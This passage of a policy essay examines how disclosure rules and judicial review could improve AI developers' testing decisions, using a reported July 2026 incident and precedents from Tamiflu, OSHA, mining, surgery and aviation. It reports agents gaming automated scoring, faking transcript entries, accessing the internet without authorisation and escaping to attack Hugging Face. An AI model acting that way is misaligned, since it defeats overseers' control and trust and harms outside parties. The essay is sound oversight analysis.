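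Because METR and Redwood investigated the agents rather than the staff, the public can read how an agent reasoned its way into joining the attack but not how a person decided to leave the evaluation running. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days at OpenAI's offices, conversations with nine researchers and an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas early press reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. They also described the agents' instructions in general terms, while Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt.

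OpenAI had a lot of control over this investigation. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had proposed. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but not the description of the investigation's scope and terms. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether it had removed anything important. They wrote that it had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they said otherwise.

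One of the redactions they marked covers how OpenAI trained and used the research model that led the attack. OpenAI withheld this information as intellectual property, but it may partly explain the attack. According to Axios, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents in training for completing tasks by unintended and unauthorised means. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

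### What the full files showed about Tamiflu

Medicine provides a precedent for what outsiders can learn from complete files. Governments stockpiled the influenza drug oseltamivir, which Roche sells as Tamiflu, in case of a pandemic. Britain alone spent £424 million on it. Governments hoped the drug would prevent serious complications as well as shorten the illness. Much of the evidence for this came from a 2003 article that pooled ten Roche-funded trials, only two of which had appeared in full in medical journals.

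Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, relied on that article in 2006. In 2009, a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that Cochrane's reviewers could not check the unpublished trials. The reviewers spent the next four years trying to get the clinical study reports, the detailed accounts that companies prepare for regulators. The European Medicines Agency released some on request, and Roche handed over full reports in 2013.

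For their new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (2014), Jefferson, Jones and colleagues used these reports instead of journal articles. They analysed 20 oseltamivir trials with 9,623 participants. The drug shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3, but the researchers found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. Patients taking it seemed to get pneumonia less often, but this effect was not statistically significant in the trials that used a detailed diagnostic form. About one extra adult vomited for every 22 treated.

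The argument continued even with the full files available. *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults* (Dobson and colleagues, 2015) used data on individual patients and was indirectly funded by Roche. It counted only patients with confirmed influenza, and found that 0.6% of those taking the drug were hospitalized, compared with 1.7% of those taking a placebo. But the two sides were now disagreeing about which patients to count, and other scientists could assess that question for themselves.

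A system card could mislead readers in the same way as the 2003 article, without containing a false statement. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it completes 30% of a set of weapons-related tasks. Staff test the model using five methods, and it completes 4%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 31% of the tasks. The card reports only the average, 11%. Anyone with the full file would see that one method took the model over the threshold, and could ask whether an attacker would be likely to use that method.

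AI developers largely design their own tests and reports, so even complete records from two companies might be hard to compare. Drug trials, by contrast, follow written protocols, and regulators specify what a clinical study report must contain.

### The value and danger of each kind of record

A legislature that wanted to open developers' files would have to set different rules for different records, because some are much more dangerous to release than others. The last column below is my own suggestion.

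| Record | What outsiders could learn | Main danger of release | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Whether the published summary is fair | Detailed answers could teach someone to cause harm | Public for scores, regulator for the answers |
| Reasons for a decision | Why the company accepted the remaining risk | Lawsuits and embarrassment | Public, with redactions |
| Dissent | Whether staff warned of the danger | Retaliation, and less candid warnings | Regulator at once, public later without names |
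| Security details | Whether the precautions were adequate | Attackers could exploit open flaws | Regulator, then public after repairs |
| Trade secrets | How training may have caused the behaviour | Rivals could copy valuable methods | Regulator and vetted researchers |

Disclosing developers' reasons for their safety decisions seems to offer the best balance of public value and danger. A memo explaining why a company thought a two-week delay was unnecessary would be of very little use to an attacker. The company would still have a reason to resist disclosure, since the memo could hurt it in court, but that is little reason for the public to accept secrecy.

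Test results are harder to classify. A score shows how dangerous a model is, but the model's answers may contain the dangerous information itself. A regulator could check a sample of the answers and confirm that the score was accurate.

Companies sometimes overstate the danger of releasing security information. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Hugging Face's account of the July attack included code and evidence from its systems, according to Forlini, whereas OpenAI's later report contained no code. Publishing a full technical account can be safe once the flaws are fixed, although organisations have different systems to protect.

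Trade secrets create the most difficult conflict, because a developer's training methods may be both its most valuable property and the cause of an accident. If every trade secret were exempt from disclosure, investigators might learn what a model did but not why.

### Tiered access and its cost

The usual compromise is tiered access. The public gets summaries, a regulator gets the full file, and vetted researchers get the parts they need under confidentiality rules. California's law and the EU's code of practice already give officials information that the public can't see. Researchers have had to rely on agreements like the one between OpenAI, METR and Redwood.

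The European Union's Digital Services Act offers a better model for researchers, although it covers social media platforms and search engines. Researchers who want to study certain risks to society can apply to a national regulator for a large platform's internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and make their results freely available. The platform can object that access would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must then suggest another way to provide the data. The regulator decides who gets access and the researcher proposes the question, whereas OpenAI had a say in both.

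Tiered access reduces public trust, because most people have to rely on the judgment of those who have seen the records. This can go wrong even when the regulator reads carefully, as happened with Tamiflu. The US Food and Drug Administration had detailed trial data years before Cochrane did, and it made Roche state on the label that the drug had not been shown to prevent serious bacterial complications. Other health authorities continued to rely on the more favourable published article, and outsiders could not examine the evidence to settle the disagreement.

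A legislature could reduce this drawback by making regulators publish a *Vaughn* index of each restricted file, with a date for reconsidering each withheld record. Vetted researchers could also have a right to say publicly that a company had withheld something important, as METR and Redwood did. Readers would still have to trust the researchers, but a company could not quietly remove the most important evidence.

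### What no disclosure rule can reveal

Staff don't record all their reasons for a decision. The on-call staff may have settled the question on 27 June in a short conversation, and someone who let the test run because a manager was impatient probably wouldn't write that down. Investigators can interview the people involved, but their memories may be poor, and they have reasons to defend themselves.

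Records can also be incomplete or false. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the transcripts they studied lacked some of the agent's activity, and that agents had faked entries in at least 96 of them. They found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Another copy of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledged that they might not have noticed if the copy they used had misled them.

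Disclosure also can't produce results from tests that nobody ran. The Tamiflu files could not show how many lives the drug would save in a severe pandemic, because Roche had tested it mostly on people with ordinary seasonal influenza. METR thinks investigators of an AI incident should ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The July transcripts can't show this, and OpenAI told the investigators that even its own researchers could no longer use the research model. A developer could publish all its records and still leave the question open, unless someone made it run the test.

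## Whether disclosure and review would change developers' decisions

Letting outsiders read every record of the July test would make the next test safer only if it led someone at a developer to decide differently. There is little direct evidence on whether AI companies would do so, but economists have measured how other firms responded when their safety records became more public, and psychologists have tested when having to explain a judgment improves it.

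### How scrutiny could help or harm

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after a security alert. If they had expected outsiders to read their reasons, they might have looked harder at what the agents were doing. An outside security researcher who saw those reasons could have spotted a mistake. Customers and investors could have pressed the company to stop, and other developers could have checked their own systems for the same problem.

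But the same staff might have settled the question by telephone to avoid leaving a record, or copied a lawyer into every message so the company could claim privilege. They might have ticked a box to confirm that somebody had reviewed the alert. Engineers might have stopped reporting small anomalies, because each report would be one more document to explain. And if every test needed a memo written to withstand a lawsuit, the company might have run fewer tests, including some that would have revealed a danger.

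The evidence from public bodies is also mixed. Members of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee prepared more once they knew the public would read their words, but they also asked fewer questions. Agencies that lose in court often change their decisions, though not always for the better. Companies may respond differently because they have to consider customers, investors and rivals.

### Where publicity made workplaces safer

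In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace-safety law, adopted a common rule for publicising violations. OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and the trade press if an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Some regional offices were already doing this. In April 2009, one of them fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local newspaper ran the story the same day.

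In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson compared workplaces with fines just above and just below OSHA's cutoff for issuing a press release. Comparing publicised firms with all others would have been misleading, because OSHA publicised the worst offenders. A workplace fined $41,000 has probably committed much the same violations as one fined $39,000, but only the larger fine leads to a press release. Johnson then looked at what inspectors later found at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres.

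Johnson reported in a 2017 draft that a press release led to 1.7 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces, a fall of 73%. Earlier research had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 28% to 48%. Inspections prompted by serious accidents also became less common nearby, which suggests that firms became safer rather than just better at satisfying inspectors.

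Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The draft put the figure at 40 or more, based on the same 73% fall in violations, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions used to convert that fall into inspections. The direction of the effect is better established than the number of inspections it equals.

Firms improved in response to OSHA's press releases only in areas where unions were strong, even if their own workers did not belong to one. Johnson attributes this to workers using the bad news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the research, adds that local news coverage made the press releases more effective. AI researchers rarely have unions, but they are scarce and can move to a rival, which may give them similar leverage. OSHA's inspections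 would be harder to reproduce. Its press releases described violations that government inspectors had found, and SB 53 gives California no inspectors.

After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, Congress used the Dodd-Frank Act to require mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety citations in their financial reports. They also had to report any imminent danger order, which inspectors issue for the most serious hazards, within four business days. A government website already showed all this information, usually within a day of the inspection, but few people visited it.

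*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) studied the 151 companies that had to comply. It compared changes at their mines with changes at mines whose owners were not registered. Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries fell by 13%. Coal mines also produced less per hour worked, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

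Investors seem to have been part of the reason. When a company reported an imminent danger order, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds sold some of their shares, particularly funds that promised socially responsible investment. Senior executives also had to certify reports that now contained their mines' citations.

The citations were already public, so the change was in who saw them. A system card on a developer's website may therefore affect its decisions less than the same facts in a document that directors sign and investors read.

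A disaster can make firms more cautious without any new disclosure rule. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, estimate that in the second year after a mine disaster, accident rates at other mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80%. Productivity fell by 11%, a loss they value at 2.51 times the safety gains.

Christensen and colleagues tried to rule out a general reaction to Upper Big Branch. They found that the two groups of mines followed similar trends before 2010 and responded similarly to a 2006 safety law, which also followed fatal accidents but applied to every mine. These checks make the disclosure rule the more likely explanation, but they can't exclude a reaction specific to 2010. Upper Big Branch belonged to a listed company, Massey Energy, so executives at other listed companies may have felt more exposed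 than private owners did.

### When firms improve the score instead

Surgeons have some choice over whom they operate on, unlike mine owners, who can't choose what a government inspector looks at. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that aren't in any database, so a surgeon could get a better score by turning away the riskiest patients.

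Early studies found that death rates after bypass surgery in New York had fallen sharply, but they counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, followed elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994. Surgeons don't choose who has a heart attack, so this group includes patients they might have refused to operate on.

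After the report cards appeared, the average severity of illness among bypass patients in the two states fell by about 4% to 5% relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients showed no such change. Healthier people got more operations and benefited slightly. Among sicker heart attack patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a normal rate of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. The evidence on deaths was mixed.

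The report cards also seem to have helped patients find suitable hospitals, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues conclude that patients were worse off overall, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or stop operating.

AI developers have more freedom than surgeons to shape their results, because they usually design the tests as well as choose the cases. They also decide how hard to look for problems. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly for escaped agents will find more of them, so OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control looks worse than the record of a rival that has reported none but may not have checked. If a disclosure law punishes high counts, the easiest response is to look less carefully. A minimum standard for monitoring, or an outside tester who picks the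 tests, would make this harder.

Another option, used in aviation, is to publish accident investigations but let people report near misses in confidence. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

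The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, the space agency, which has no power to punish them, took over the scheme in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics now send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff remove identifying details, alert people who can fix the hazard, and put many of the reports in a public database. If the FAA later finds that someone who filed a report broke a rule, it normally waives the penalty, provided the mistake was inadvertent and was reported within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

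Nobody can say how many crashes the system has prevented. It covers the whole country, so researchers have no comparison group, and the number of reports depends partly on how willing people are to file them. But many people would probably not file these reports if they were going to be publicized.

SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports from the public, but it doesn't offer relief from penalties, as the aviation reporting system does, and it doesn't require reports of most near misses. The aviation system would also be difficult to copy because there are so few frontier developers. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands of others, but readers could easily guess which company had lost control of hundreds of agents. Any relief from penalties would also have to bind everyone who could use the report against the developer, including state attorneys general and private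 claimants.

### When having to explain a judgment improves it

These studies measure what firms did but can't show whether anyone thought more carefully. Psychologists have tested that directly by telling some people they will have to justify a judgment and comparing them with people who don't have to.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on accountability and concluded that people are most likely to examine their own reasoning if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they must explain that opinion to an audience whose views they don't know. Self-examination is also more likely if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, cares how people reached their conclusion, and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told *Government Executive* (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

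In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence analysts, Tetlock and Mellers list experiments on accountability that had mixed results. People who had to answer for their judgments sometimes estimated probabilities better and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other experiments they became more defensive, gave weight to irrelevant information, or stuck with a failing course because they had already invested in it.

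A reviewing judge meets some of these conditions. Before a test begins, staff don't know which judge might hear a challenge or what that judge will think of the plan, but they do know the judge will ask about their reasoning. However, few judges are well informed about containing AI agents. A chief executive who wants the results quickly is a much worse audience, because staff know which answer would please him.

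The on-call staff's situation in June fit these conditions poorly. The evaluation was already under way, so asking them to justify it could have led them to defend it. Requiring written reasons would therefore probably do more good before an evaluation starts, or if people who hadn't approved the evaluation decided whether to continue it.

Even well-designed accountability may do little to improve decisions. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments in which people had to justify a random selection of their judgments. This didn't change their accuracy or how they reached their answers, although they became less confident in the judgments they had to justify. These were laboratory tasks, which can't show how an experienced engineer would respond to the prospect of a court case.

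Judicial review mostly holds people to account for how they make decisions. Tetlock and Mellers warn that this kind of accountability can become a show of rigour to satisfy critics. Judging people by outcomes also causes problems. Managers at the food company H. J. Heinz got bonuses only if earnings had risen from the previous year, so they manipulated the timing of shipments.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest trying mixtures of the two. A developer could have each test team write down the probability that its agents will stay contained, with its reasons, and later check the predictions against what happened. This would not work if failures were extremely rare, but OpenAI's count suggests they are not.

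### Procedures as a substitute for safety

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies come to adopt procedures that look like compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not clearly define it. Edelman's 1992 article, as summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, argued that employers therefore had to work out for themselves what the law meant and how to measure whether they were obeying it.

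Many employers wrote anti-harassment policies and set up grievance procedures. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that employers, and later judges, came to treat these measures as symbols of compliance. Employers had in effect helped write the standard that courts used to judge them.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal discrimination judgments from the first 35 years after the Act. It found that some judges treated the existence of a procedure as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, without checking whether the procedure worked, and that employers were much more likely to win in those cases. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because employers with formal procedures may also discriminate less, but judges can't tell effective procedures from ineffective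 ones without checking.

SB 53 leaves developers to decide what an adequate safety framework contains. Once every developer has a safety committee and a standard form for its reports, a judge with no technical training who reviews a developer's decision might accept the committee's approval as proof that somebody had properly assessed the risk.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that AI companies' safety methods can also influence what the law requires. They say companies can present themselves as the technical authority by promoting their own evaluations and voluntary commitments, and so steer regulators towards letting the industry govern itself. One of their examples is Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, California's earlier AI bill, in which Dario Amodei argued that the science of evaluating models was too new for lawmakers to be very prescriptive.

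Yew and Judge identify a business incentive, which is weaker evidence than a finding that regulators changed their approach because of it, and they don't claim that evaluations are useless. Amodei's argument also has some merit, since a law that required today's tests could force developers to keep using bad ones. Legislators could avoid this by requiring evidence that a test detects danger, without specifying which test to use.

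### What developers changed in 2026

OpenAI kept testing despite the warnings in May and June, but after the July attack became public it suspended training, added a safety review and started work on a new version of its framework. Publicity may have prompted these changes, but so may the attack itself, since an attack on another company was much more alarming than the earlier warnings. OpenAI might have made the same changes if only its own staff and Hugging Face had known about the attack.

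If Anthropic was right that its six-week training delay was unrelated to the incidents, the delay isn't evidence that the incidents or the publicity about them had an effect.

Anthropic and Meta may have disclosed their own breaches because a similar company was in the news, much as workplaces near a firm that OSHA had publicised responded to that publicity. But they also learned from OpenAI's disclosure that models under test could break out and attack third parties. A private warning might have led them to search their logs, but probably not to publish what they found.

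*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to SB 53 when it asked for a stronger law on 21 August. The company wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing, and better cybersecurity throughout a model's development. The changes would also bind its rivals. Engadget adds that OpenAI hinted that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, which would help a company that faces different rules in different states. The attack may have changed OpenAI's view of regulation, but the request doesn't show that its staff now judge a risky test differently.

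Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it openly removed that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Because Anthropic published its policy, outsiders could see and criticise the change, but their scrutiny did not prevent it. Scrutiny may even have given Anthropic a reason to remove the pledge, since breaking a public promise is more embarrassing than withdrawing it in advance.

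To separate the effect of publicity from that of the incident itself, researchers would need to compare similar incidents that did and did not become public. OSHA's cutoff allowed something close to this comparison. It is harder with AI because outsiders rarely know about the incidents that stayed secret, only a handful of companies are involved, and subpoenas and lawsuits followed soon after the news coverage.

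Developers' records could provide a little evidence. OpenAI took 17 days to disclose that its agents had broken into its own systems, and messages from that period could show what staff changed before the public knew. This would be an imperfect test, because the attack on Hugging Face was already in the news.

### A reasoned review of the July test

The July incident can also illustrate what judicial review would add. Suppose a statute required a developer to give written reasons before testing a model whose refusals it had reduced, and again before restarting a test after a security problem. Suppose it also let someone at risk challenge those reasons in court under the standard from *State Farm*, the seatbelt case.

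The on-call staff's choice on 27 June might still count as day-to-day management. A better target would be the decision in July to resume the cyber evaluations, after staff had rebuilt the shared system that the agents destabilised. To defend that decision, OpenAI would have needed a record containing:

- what it hoped to learn, and why a less dangerous test would not have been enough;
- the ways in which agents might escape, with evidence that staff had closed each one;
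- the earlier warnings, including the message board and the unauthorised internet access that staff had seen in May;
- the alternatives, such as cutting the network connection, running fewer agents or waiting;
- the events that would require someone to stop the test, and who had the power to stop it;
- any objections from staff, and the answers they received;
- the name of the person who approved the restart, and the date.

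The judge could test these reasons, but would have to leave some questions to the company or the legislature.

| The court could ask | The court could not decide |
|---|---|
| Did the person who approved the restart know about the earlier warnings? | Whether measuring a model's hacking ability is worthwhile |
| What evidence supported the claim that the environment was isolated? | Which of two credible containment designs is better |
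| Why did staff reject the option of cutting the network connection? | How much risk to strangers is acceptable, unless the statute sets a limit |
| Did the company follow its own framework? | Whether reasons the company thought of later would justify the restart |

Suppose staff had written only that they had rebuilt the system and that the environment was "highly isolated". A judge would probably send the decision back because that explanation leaves out the internet access in May. If staff had instead written that they had removed the message board, scanned the network and found no route out, the judge would probably defer to that technical finding, even if the scan had missed the route that the agents later used. OpenAI would then have won the case without preventing its models' attack on Hugging Face.

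Most of the benefit would therefore have to come before any case reached court. An engineer who has to write that a scan found no route out must first run the scan, and may find a route. The prospect of review gives the company a reason to insist on the scan. But it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to draft a standard paragraph about scans, which staff could paste into every approval whether or not they had run one. A judge who wanted to prevent this would have to ask for the scan results.

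### Whether review could come in time

The attack began two weeks after the 27 June alert and one week after the agents destabilised the shared system. An outsider could hardly have got an emergency order in that time unless the developer had to notify someone before resuming the test.

Requests for records are no faster. Protect Democracy waited 84 days for the government to refuse its request for the White House framework, even though it had sued to speed up the reply. On an index of model capabilities that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. A model that took the lead on the day of the request would typically have lost it about five weeks before the refusal.

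| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Security alert to the start of the attack on Hugging Face | 14 |
| Deadline for a developer to report a critical safety incident under SB 53 | 15 |
| Deadline for a US agency to answer an ordinary FOI request | about 28 |
| Median time a model leads Epoch AI's index | about 49 |
| Protect Democracy's request to the government's refusal | 84 |
| Start of the attack to California's lawsuit | 128 |

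The comparison with Epoch AI's index somewhat exaggerates the problem. People keep using a model after a better one appears, so evidence about the older model's dangers still matters to them. A developer may also use the same test environment and approval process for its next model, so a ruling on an old decision could improve both. Delay does the most harm when a decision can't be reversed, as with publishing a model's weights or restarting a test from which agents can escape.

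For those decisions, somebody would need the power to look at the record and order a pause before the developer acts. This could be a regulator, or an outside evaluator working inside the company if the law or a contract gave them that power. A court could review the order afterwards, including an order that let the test go ahead. A two-day delay seems acceptable for a test that runs for weeks, but the same delay on every routine experiment would encourage staff to classify risky tests as routine. The law would therefore need to define which tests require approval, and someone outside the test team would have to apply the definition.
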